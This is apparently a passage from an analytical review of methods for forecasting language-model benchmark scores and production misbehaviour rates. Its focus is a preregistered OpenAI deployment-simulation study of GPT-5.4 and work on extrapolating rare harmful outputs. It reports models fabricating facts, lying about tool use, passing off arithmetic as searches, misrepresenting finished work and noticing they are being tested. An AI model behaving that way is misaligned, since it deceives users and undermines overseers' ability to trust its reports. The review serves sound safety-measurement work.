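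These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The team excluded two tasks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because their results were noisier. It also scored models by which answer text they gave the highest probability, because the ability to choose a letter from A to D doesn't appear until a model has several billion parameters. Chance also helped on BoolQ, where the complete forecast for the smaller target was off by only 1.8% because two larger errors partly cancelled out. The loss forecast was off by 11.4%, and the accuracy curve was off by 4.3% even when given the true loss.

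The team found that tasks on which a small model's loss fluctuated most near the end of training tended to have worse accuracy curves, with a correlation of 0.82 across ten tasks. A developer could identify those tasks beforehand and give them wider intervals.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curves with a neural network trained on the training histories of public models. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves. It uses accuracy measurements from earlier in a model's training, so its predictions are easier to make than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, which used no data from GPT-4's training run.

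Small models often score near zero on hard tests, which leaves the accuracy curve almost unconstrained. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, address this by giving the models part of a worked solution. A model that solves no problems unaided may solve a fifth of them with half the solution, and that score can separate it from a weaker model. In its simplest form, the team's curve is

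accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₁ × log C + b₂ × H + b₃)))

where H is the amount of help. The team fits the curve to small models at every level of help, then sets H to zero to forecast a larger model's unaided score.

The hinted method had a median error of 4.3 points on three mathematics and general-knowledge tests, compared with 21 for an ordinary fit. In the most extreme case, an ordinary curve based on two small Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% for the largest model, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. The hinted method was closer in 17 of 19 main comparisons, but those excluded families in which every model already scored above zero, where an ordinary fit would have had more usable data. The method also needs a correct worked solution to each problem, which may not exist for new and very hard tests.

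For the Delphi ladder, the team used a variant in which a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each word. Training each small model several times with different random seeds reduced the average forecast error from 10.2 points, with only the original run at each size, to 3.3. A developer who trains each small model once may therefore mistake random variation between training runs for a trend.

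### Forecasting from other people's models

Few outsiders can afford to train a ladder. Earlier researchers, including Owen, had instead fitted sigmoid (S-shaped) curves relating benchmark scores to compute. Owen pooled public models from different families, although some families get more from the same compute than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, deal with this by estimating each model's general abilities, S, from its scores on standard tests. They then use two relations:

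S = θ × log C + ν, with θ and ν different for each family

accuracy on a new task = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w × S + c))), with w and c the same for every family

S has three components, which explain about 97% of the variation in standard test scores among 77 models. The team fitted its curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and tested them on the 30 trained with more. Its forecasts of supposedly emergent abilities, such as unscrambling words, were much more accurate than forecasts based on compute alone. The team preregistered its curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B. They predicted performance on the main tasks well.

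Unlike a ladder forecast, this method can predict a model's score on an expensive test from its scores on cheap standard tests only once the model exists. Before then, the forecaster also has to predict S from compute, which reintroduces the differences between model families. The evidence on AI agents is also limited. Ruan and colleagues correctly predicted that GPT-4 would do far better than weaker models on two sets of agent tasks, but they name only GPT-4 and Claude-2 as held out.

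### Where optimists and sceptics differ

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was mostly noise, or showed no trend. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a two-parameter curve closely fits the rise in accuracy with training budget, in models of up to 17 billion parameters.

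The two studies set different standards. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its accuracy was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They classed sudden jumps as irregular, even when an S-shaped curve would fit them. Bhagia and colleagues used S-shaped curves and forecast several tasks well. But as the worked example shows, a curve that fits the scores after a jump may not have been predictable from the scores before it.

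Forecasts also depend on the text used to measure loss. In the data that Lourie and colleagues examined, the apparent ranking of two training datasets for a question-answering task reversed when the team measured loss on computer code instead of web text. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that loss tracks ability well as long as the training data stay the same. A developer who improves the data between the smaller models and the final one can't rely on that relationship.

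Averaging over many tasks makes trends smoother, which fits the optimistic view of forecasting. But Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that a smooth overall trend can hide differences between groups within the test. If a model gains 10 points on one task and loses 4 on another, a forecast of a 3-point average gain would be exactly right but wouldn't help someone who needed to know about the second task. This matters more if the second task measures a dangerous ability.

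Studies also differ in how far they extrapolate, both in compute and in the ratio of training tokens to parameters. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* kept that ratio fixed. Bhagia and colleagues' small models had 20 to 200 tokens per parameter, while their target models had roughly 380 to 570, which may help explain why their direct forecasts were so inaccurate.

The accuracy of a forecast depends more on whether the small models show any ability on the task than on how close their compute is to the large model's. The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. An ordinary fit to the smaller models' scores missed by 12 points, even when it included models with a tenth of the compute, because most of the smaller models scored near zero. With hints, van Adrichem and colleagues came within 3 points using models with at most a thousandth of the compute.

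The sceptics' 39% describes one collection of tasks and one definition of a predictable trend, so it is not the probability that a developer's forecast will be right. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may overcome the difficulties. The optimists' errors of a few points are also a poor guide to accuracy on difficult new tests. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier methods had not been tested on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. Before relying on a forecast, a developer should check the method on the same task, with larger models held out.

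### What post-training, tools and extra thinking change

A ladder forecast usually describes a model at the end of pretraining, when it has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can change scores substantially without changing pretraining compute. In the worked example, if post-training improved the model as much as ten times the compute would, the forecast would rise from 62% to 74%.

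*Prescriptive Scaling* estimates the high end of the scores that post-trained models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute, and how stable that boundary is over time. This upper estimate is useful for judging what a model might become capable of, but it doesn't predict a particular model's score, and most models should fall below it.

If the developer knows which techniques it will use, it can fit a separate curve for each. Ruan and colleagues did this for chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning, and for self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers. The gain from chain-of-thought grew as models became more capable, while the further gain from self-consistency grew much less. A developer who assumed the same gain at every scale would have made a systematic error.

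Using extra computation when answering can help one model and harm another. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model takes the majority of five independent attempts. Voting raises accuracy from 60% to 68% for a model that is right 60% of the time on each attempt, but lowers it from 40% to 32% for one that is right 40% of the time. A small model's results could therefore suggest that voting is useless when it would help the larger model.

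Forecasting is even harder when a benchmark involves tools, because small models may be unable to use them at all. The choice of harness also adds uncertainty, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

Post-training also gives the developer some control over the outcome. A developer that has forecast a score of 75% can keep training on similar tasks until the model reaches it. The forecast would then be accurate even if the developer didn't understand how the model would develop. To prevent this, the developer can fix the post-training plan in advance and publish separate forecasts for the model before and after post-training. If the first forecast is right and the second is wrong, the developer probably misjudged what post-training would add.

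### How outside forecasters did in 2025

Developers can use public forecasts as a reference class, a set of similar past forecasts that shows how large an error to expect. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The starting scores below include the result for OpenAI's o3 where the review gives one.

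| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, use of a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 points. Predicting no change from the starting scores would have been off by an average of 30. Only the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high, and it barely beat the no-change baseline, missing by 7 points instead of 9.

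Respondents who explained their SWE-bench forecasts expected reasoning models to be good at such tasks and developers to work hard on the benchmark. Epoch AI finds those arguments reasonable and doubts that faulty questions held scores down, citing estimates that 5–10% were faulty. OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the full set, which casts doubt on that conclusion. Epoch AI also found that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to do slightly better than all of them combined to reach the panel's forecast of 88%.

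The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI suggests two causes, based on respondents' explanations. Some respondents reasoned from the test's difficulty and didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores that might draw attention to their models' hacking ability. Those respondents were partly forecasting what companies would disclose, so their error doesn't only come from misjudging the models.

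The reported result can also change after a forecast is scored. Epoch AI first used 66.3% as the OSWorld result and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the panel's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

A developer forecasting its own model a few months ahead should usually do better than the panel, since it knows the model's size, training and early results. If its errors are as large as the panel's, that private information has added little. Five benchmarks in one year are too few to set a firm standard, though, because one unexpected advance could have raised several scores at once.

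### The best score by a date and the score of one model

The panel forecast the best score that anyone would report by a deadline, while a developer's forecast for a named model covers only that model, whenever it comes out. Suppose five companies will each release a model before the deadline, and each model's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The right forecast for each model is 70%, but the best of the five will score about 76% on average. A developer that forecast 70% for its model and scored 70% has met its forecast, even if the forecast for the best score was 76%.

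A forecast of the best score by a given date depends on more than how well one model performs. If a company postpones its model by a month, a forecast of the best score by December may fail, while a forecast of that model's score remains unresolved. New companies, better harnesses and extra attempts can all raise the best score without any change to that model. If a company keeps a high score secret, the best published score may be lower than the best score achieved.

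A forecast of the best result models will achieve by a given date can also prove too low long before that date, but it normally can't prove too high until then. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), for example, the writer's mid-January forecast of the 50% time horizon that AI models would reach on software tasks in 2026 already looked clearly too conservative by early March. Anyone who scores a set of year-end forecasts in March will find some too low and almost none too high, even if the forecasters were equally likely to err in either direction.

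## A preregistered test on production traffic

A benchmark score is a poor guide to how often a model will mislead or harass its users. Forecasting those rates requires something close to real conversations. Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's real conversations to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 Thinking, then measured the actual rates in about 700,000 conversations from its second and third weeks in service. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, the same median error as reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

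### How deployment simulation works

Suppose a user asks GPT-5.2 for a soup recipe, gets one, and then asks how to adapt it for 30 guests. The team keeps the conversation up to that last message, deletes GPT-5.2's answer and has GPT-5.4 write its own. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from the recent traffic of the model in service, and keep each conversation up to that message.
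2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any important ones to the list, and freeze the grading prompt for each behaviour.
5. Grade the new replies. The share that shows a behaviour is the forecast of its rate.
6. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic.

Drawing messages instead of whole conversations gives long conversations more weight, which is appropriate for measuring a rate per response. The same sample can also be used to measure all 20 behaviours and any that the developer adds later, so nobody has to guess which requests will cause problems. However, the sample may contain no examples of rare behaviours. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

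In each replayed conversation, GPT-5.4 writes only one reply, and all the earlier replies are still GPT-5.2's. The replay therefore doesn't capture how users' messages might change after they talk to GPT-5.4 for a while. In preliminary experiments, the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

### What the team registered, and when

The team filed its first forecasts with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, on 6 March 2026. The measurement window ran from 12 to 26 March. The team then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, leaving the behaviours, window, hypotheses, scoring rule and statistical tests unchanged. The team says no member looked at the outcomes until 21 April. It found and corrected two errors after that.

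The main analysis uses the April forecasts. These were made without knowledge of the outcomes, but more than three weeks after the window had closed, so OpenAI couldn't have used them to decide whether to release the model. Only the March forecasts could have informed that decision.

Even the March registration may have come a day after the release. Williams and colleagues say it preceded the release, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, is dated 5 March. A forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, also gives 5 March as the release date, and a window that opens on 12 March, seven days after release, implies the same. A day's delay would hardly matter for the test, since the window had not yet opened.

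The system card also made one forecast public. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, equivalent to 46.6 violations per 100,000. The actual rate was 63.4, although OpenAI had expected it to be lower than the estimate because the estimate ignored safeguards outside the model. The revised forecast of 36.5 was further off than the one in the card, so a more realistic replay did not improve every forecast.

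The team had two main hypotheses, that its forecasts would have a lower mean NLL than the previous-rate baseline, and that they would have a lower mean NLL than forecasts converted from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's collection of difficult user prompts. The second covers only nine kinds of harmful content, because Challenging Prompts has no tests for the rest. Williams and colleagues report the results at each stage:

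| Forecasts | Closer than previous rate | p-value | Closer than Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First registration, 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised and blind, 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

### Results against the two baselines

The simulation never showed a reliable advantage over the previous rates, and after the corrections its mean NLL was slightly worse. The p-value of 0.66 means that about two-thirds of the possible sign patterns in the sign-flip test would have favoured the simulation at least as much as the observed pattern did. These results don't establish that repeating the previous rates is the better method, because 20 behaviours from one release are a small sample.

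A single wrong number explains the whole change from 0.20 to 0.66. The registration gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000, when the true figure was 267.7. The outcome was 322.3, so the mistake made the baseline look wrong by a factor of 4.4 instead of 1.2 on the most common behaviour in the study. In NLL per response, averaged over the 20 behaviours, correcting it raises the difference between simulation and baseline by

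(0.000996 + 0.001215) / 20 = 0.000111

where 0.000996 is the simulation's disadvantage on fabricated facts with the right baseline, and 0.001215 is its apparent advantage with the wrong one. The reported difference rose by exactly that much, from −0.000078 to +0.000032. The team deserves credit for publishing a correction that hurt its own result.

The other correction repaired a coding error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts and made them stronger. The simulation still beat them, with p = 0.047, but the team doesn't call that result confirmatory, because it settled the analysis after seeing the outcomes. The result is also fragile. Nine behaviours have 512 possible sign patterns, and 24 of them favour the simulation at least as much as the observed pattern does, so the p-value is 24/512. Leaving out any one of non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content or extremism would raise it to 24/256,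 or 0.094.

The results for non-violent wrongdoing show why Challenging Prompts did so badly. GPT-5.2 had given unsafe answers to 7.7% of the Challenging Prompts in this category and GPT-5.4 gave none, so the conversion produced a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4 per 100,000, close to GPT-5.2's 13.3, because the improvement on those prompts barely affected how the new model behaved with ordinary users.

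This baseline was also fairly easy to beat. Over the same nine behaviours, forecasting with GPT-5.2's production rates, without any new testing, gave about 95% of the simulation's total NLL advantage over Challenging Prompts. The comparison is more useful as a warning against converting difficult-prompt scores into production rates than as evidence for replaying conversations.

### Whether misbehaviour rises or falls

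A developer deciding on a release may care more about whether a behaviour will get worse than about its exact rate. To predict the change, Williams and colleagues compared the behaviour's simulated rate in the new model with that in the old one. If the replay understates both rates by the same factor, the error cancels in the comparison. The team also ran the method on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose outcomes were already known.

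The published rates for the nine kinds of harmful content allow a comparison by release. The factor errors below are geometric means, calculated from rounded rates.

| Release | Simulation's factor error | Previous rate's factor error | Simulation's direction right | Challenging Prompts' direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, retrospective | 1.4× | 2.4× | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2, retrospective | 2.1× | 1.5× | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
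| GPT-5.4, blind | 1.5× | 1.6× | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The simulation did best on GPT-5.1, when several rates rose sharply. Hate, for example, rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000, and the simulation predicted a rise, though only to 20.2. On GPT-5.2, its forecasts were less accurate than the previous rates. It predicted that sexual content would fall, but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. It forecast 6.2 for violent wrongdoing, but the actual rate was 24.9. On GPT-5.4, the only release with blind forecasts, the two methods predicted the direction equally well.

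Across the three releases, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Three of the simulation's four extra successes were on extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts in Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no change each time, and the team scored it as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 17 of 24 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. A test that can't register any change has a real weakness, but the simulation's success on extremism also rested on little evidence. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rates were 0.8 and 1.3 per 100,000, a difference of one case in 200,000 replies.

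The team emphasises a more striking result. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by at least 1.5×, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Including the other behaviours, for which Challenging Prompts makes no forecast, lowers the simulation's figure to 84%. It makes sense to care most about large changes, but nobody can identify this subset before release because it depends on the outcome.

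A developer can select cases only by what a test predicts. Among cases where a method's own measure changed by at least 1.5×, the simulation was right in 10 of 12 (83%) and Challenging Prompts in 13 of 17 (76%). With so few cases, that gap could easily be chance, but a developer who saw a large simulated change would still have had good reason to take it seriously.

Selecting behaviours by how much their rates actually changed also favours the simulation over GPT-5.2's rates, because a forecast of no change is bound to be off by at least 1.5× on any behaviour that changed by that much. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least 1.5×, and on 3 of the other 9. Among the eight behaviours for which the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5× in either direction from GPT-5.2's rate, the simulation came closer on four and GPT-5.2's rate came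 closer on the other four.

### What a correlation of 0.91 measures

Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecasts and outcomes on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that the simulation can predict how a new model will behave, because some misbehaviours are far more common than others in every model. GPT-5.4's rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000, and any forecaster who knew roughly which behaviours were common would achieve a high correlation.

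The previous-rate baseline shows how much of the correlation comes from these stable differences. Across the 20 GPT-5.4 behaviours, the simulation's estimates correlate with the outcomes at about 0.88 and GPT-5.2's rates at about 0.87, so GPT-5.2's rates alone would have given nearly the same correlation without any simulation.

A more demanding test correlates the predicted change from GPT-5.2's rate with the actual change, again using logarithms. That correlation is about 0.39 for the 20 behaviours, and about 0.73 without calculator hacking, for which the forecast was very bad. The simulation therefore seems to help predict which rates will change. Both correlations may be somewhat too high, because GPT-5.2's measured rate is used to calculate both the predicted and the actual change. If that rate was too low by chance, the error would push both changes upward.

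### The calculator-hacking miss

Calculator hacking, or passing off browser arithmetic as a search, first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most frequent misbehaviour in any of the releases that OpenAI studied. By GPT-5.2 the rate had fallen to 11.0 per 100,000 conversations. The simulation predicted a further fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 21 times that, or roughly 250 cases in the 700,000 conversations instead of the predicted 12.

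The team's replay of GPT-5.4's own production traffic separates the error into two parts:

forecast / outcome = (forecast / replay of GPT-5.4's own traffic) × (replay of GPT-5.4's own traffic / outcome)

The first ratio measures the effect of changed traffic, and the second measures how faithful the replay is. The two errors can partly cancel. If a change in traffic makes a forecast 2× too high and the replay makes it 3× too low, the forecast is 1.5× too low overall.

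Since changed traffic alone never produced an error larger than about 2.5×, the replay must have understated calculator hacking by a factor of at least 8. The team suspects most such errors arose because it generated the replayed replies with different software from the production service, and says it has since fixed this. The explanation is plausible for calculator hacking, which depends on a browser tool, but it needs to be tested on a later release.

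The miss also affects how much to trust the search for new misbehaviours. The team found that its automated audit, applied to a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, would have discovered calculator hacking before release. The team calls this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. If the behaviour had been new in GPT-5.4, a replay of 200,000 conversations would have contained only three or four cases. The audit could easily have missed it, even though it affected 1 in every 2,800 real responses.

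The small effect of changed traffic is encouraging, but the evidence comes from two similar models released three months apart. A model with new tools could attract different users and requests, and the team warns against assuming that the method would still work.

### Variation from week to week

The team found that, for the median behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed from one model to the next. Replacing the model mattered more only among the largest changes. The analysis excludes weeks with little data, as well as GPT-5.4, because two weeks of traffic are too few for the comparison.

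This makes the choice of past conversations important. The GPT-5.2 conversations ran from 11 December to 31 January, so the newest were 40 days old when the GPT-5.4 window opened, and many came from the winter holidays. The team chose a long period to cover more kinds of use, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. It can't be sure, because changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. A developer could publish the previous model's range of weekly rates beside each forecast, so readers could see which predicted changes were larger than ordinary variation.

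### Simulating the tools of coding agents

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and send network requests. Each result depends on the state of systems that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harms the developer is trying to forecast.

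Williams and colleagues had a second language model invent the result of each tool call. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate model. The tool simulator, also GPT-5.4, had four aids:

- the original task record, so that an identical call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
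- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

The record also lets the simulator reproduce failures, such as a lost connection. Unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a replay in which every tool works could make a model look safer than it is. A commenter on the forum version of Williams and colleagues' announcement suggests that tool errors also make models wonder whether they are being tested, and that this is why such thoughts were rarer in replays without tool simulation than in real use.

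To measure realism, the team showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the start of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. This judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, about what guessing would give. The test depends on how well the judge can detect simulations. The team improved the instructions for both the judge and the simulator over eight rounds, but the two were the same model and may share blind spots.

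The misbehaviour rates are more direct evidence. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, the rates were close to the real ones ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI). This was an easy case, because a model repeating its own task will often make the same tool calls, and the simulator can copy the recorded results. The simulator has to invent more results for a new model that works differently. The team predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but did not compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. The experiment is therefore evidence that the simulated tools are realistic, but it does not show that they lead to accurate forecasts.

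### What outsiders can check

Press coverage did little to test the claims. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeated the 92% and 54% figures and explained that the forecasts were blind, but did not mention that they were no more accurate than the previous rates. OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" without mentioning the revision after release. It compares the simulation with the previous-rate baseline only for behaviours that changed by at least 1.5×, where the simulation did better.

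Outsiders can recalculate the scores from the published rates, but they can't repeat the main experiment, because the conversations are private. The team therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who let them publish their conversations. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of the WildChat conversations.

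The average factor error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent OpenAI traffic. The team also used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a behaviour, and was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These predictions are useful to an outsider without production data, but not accurate enough to settle a close comparison between two models.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between WildChat and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. They also ranked the models within each category, so that stable differences between common and rare behaviours would not affect the result. The average rank correlation was 0.57, so WildChat captures some real differences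 between models. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 also appeared in the WildChat test at close to its production rate.

Sheahan and Carroll say WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most connected with agents as for the others. Those six are calculator hacking, lying about tools, fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty, misrepresenting finished work and falsely promising to work in the background. Yet they also give an average factor error of only 3.6× for the eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include these six. A factor error is never below 1, so the two figures can't come from the same calculation. The 37 probably reflects a few extreme misses, and an auditor shouldn't read it as the typical error.

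The old conversations are a likely cause of these failures. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so they gave the models few occasions to use tools or carry out long tasks. A newer public collection with tool use might work better, though it would also need checking against production data.

Outside auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average factor error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6× to 4.0×. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the model had doubts.

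Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 to check each reply for misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an automated audit by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and the two tests ranked them almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The match is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may mainly measure ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. GPT-5.4 may also have been biased towards OpenAI's models. Replacing it with OpenAI's o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 could have the same bias. A better check would compare the ranking with how often each company's models misbehave in real use, which would require the other three companies to measure and release those rates.

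## Behaviours too rare to appear in a pre-release sample

Replaying past conversations can miss rare misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing one, but the released model would fail about 100 times in a billion conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts most test sets at hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions of requests a day.

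### What a clean sample rules out

If the true rate is p and the N responses are independent, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − p)^N. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

A developer who finds no cases of a behaviour in 100,000 responses can rule out rates above about 3 per 100,000, because any higher rate would produce a sample with no cases less than 5% of the time. This upper bound is known as the rule of three. The Jeffreys-smoothed forecast from the same sample is 0.5 per 100,000. Over a billion responses, the forecast implies 5,000 cases and the bound implies up to 30,000, so a developer should publish both. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10 million would require 30 million responses with no cases.

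Finding no cases of a fault in 100,000 responses gives a 95% upper bound of 3 per 100,000 only if the responses are independent. Suppose they come from 10,000 users with ten each, and the fault affects either all of a user's responses or none. The developer then has only 10,000 independent trials, and the bound rises to 30 per 100,000. If the correlation within users is 0.3, the beta-binomial model gives a bound of about 7 per 100,000. Grading errors can also raise the bound. If the grader catches only half of all cases, the original bound doubles to 6 per 100,000.

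### The rarest new behaviour OpenAI's audit could detect

Besides its two hypotheses about forecast accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 study registered a third, that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would reach a certain rate in ChatGPT traffic. To set that rate, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would recognise any new type that appeared at least 10 times in the sample. They allowed for up to 10 new types and a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is the lowest rate θ for which

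P(fewer than 10 cases in N responses) ≤ 0.05 / 10

For rare events, this probability depends almost entirely on the expected number of cases, N × θ, and it falls to 0.5% when that number is 20. With about 700,000 responses, the threshold is 20 / 700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000. Most of the increase over the rule of three comes from requiring 10 cases:

| Cases needed | New types allowed for | Expected cases at the threshold | Threshold per 100,000 |
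|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 2.86 |

The audit found no new type of behaviour. If its assumptions hold, this is good evidence that no new type reached a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 responses in the traffic sampled. But a new behaviour could still occur 28,000 times in every billion responses without reaching that rate. GPT-5.4's rarest tracked behaviour, saying in its reasoning that it was being tested, occurred at 2.2 per 100,000, so a new behaviour that rare would also have been below the threshold.

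This audit used conversations from after the release. Before release, the team had about 200,000 conversations to replay, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 10 per 100,000 for that sample. Five of the 20 tracked behaviours were rarer than that in production.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the audit catches every behaviour that appears 10 times in its sample. The only evidence for this is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. One success in one attempt rules out very little, since even an audit that catches only 5% of new types of behaviour would have a 5% chance of succeeding on a single attempt.

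If the audit detects only half of the occurrences and 10 detections are required, the threshold doubles to 5.7 per 100,000. If it never classifies some type of response as misbehaviour, no sample is large enough to reveal that type. OpenAI could measure how often the audit misses whole types by planting 10 examples of each of 30 invented misbehaviours in the sample. If the audit found all 30 types, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 10% on its miss rate for such types.

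### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that has so far produced only harmless replies may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They forecast how high the largest p will be among many more prompts than they tested:

1. Estimate p for each test prompt and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
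2. Take the ten highest scores.
3. Fit the line ln(share) = a × score + b, where "share" is the fraction of test prompts that score at least as high, and a is negative.
4. For n later prompts, set the share to 1/n, which gives score = −(ln n + b) / a.
5. Convert the score back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−score)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line. The method assumes a Gumbel tail, though the team gives reasons to expect one here.

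Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the riskiest has a 1 in 10⁴ chance of producing a harmful reply and the tenth riskiest has a 1 in 10⁶ chance. On a line through those two points, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, from 6 to 4, then to 2.67 and 1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore have about a 1 in 60 chance, even though testers who drew one reply to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have seen no harmful replies. The forecast is sensitive to the top few test prompts. If the riskiest of them had a 1 in 3,000 chance instead, the forecast would be about 1 in 15.

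Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The team used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of eliciting the instructions among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts, for two Claude models and their base versions. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders (a factor of about 250) for a baseline that fitted a normal curve to all the scores. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, and the baseline did so in 72%.

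The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore often useful but occasionally very wrong, and it doesn't give uncertainty intervals.

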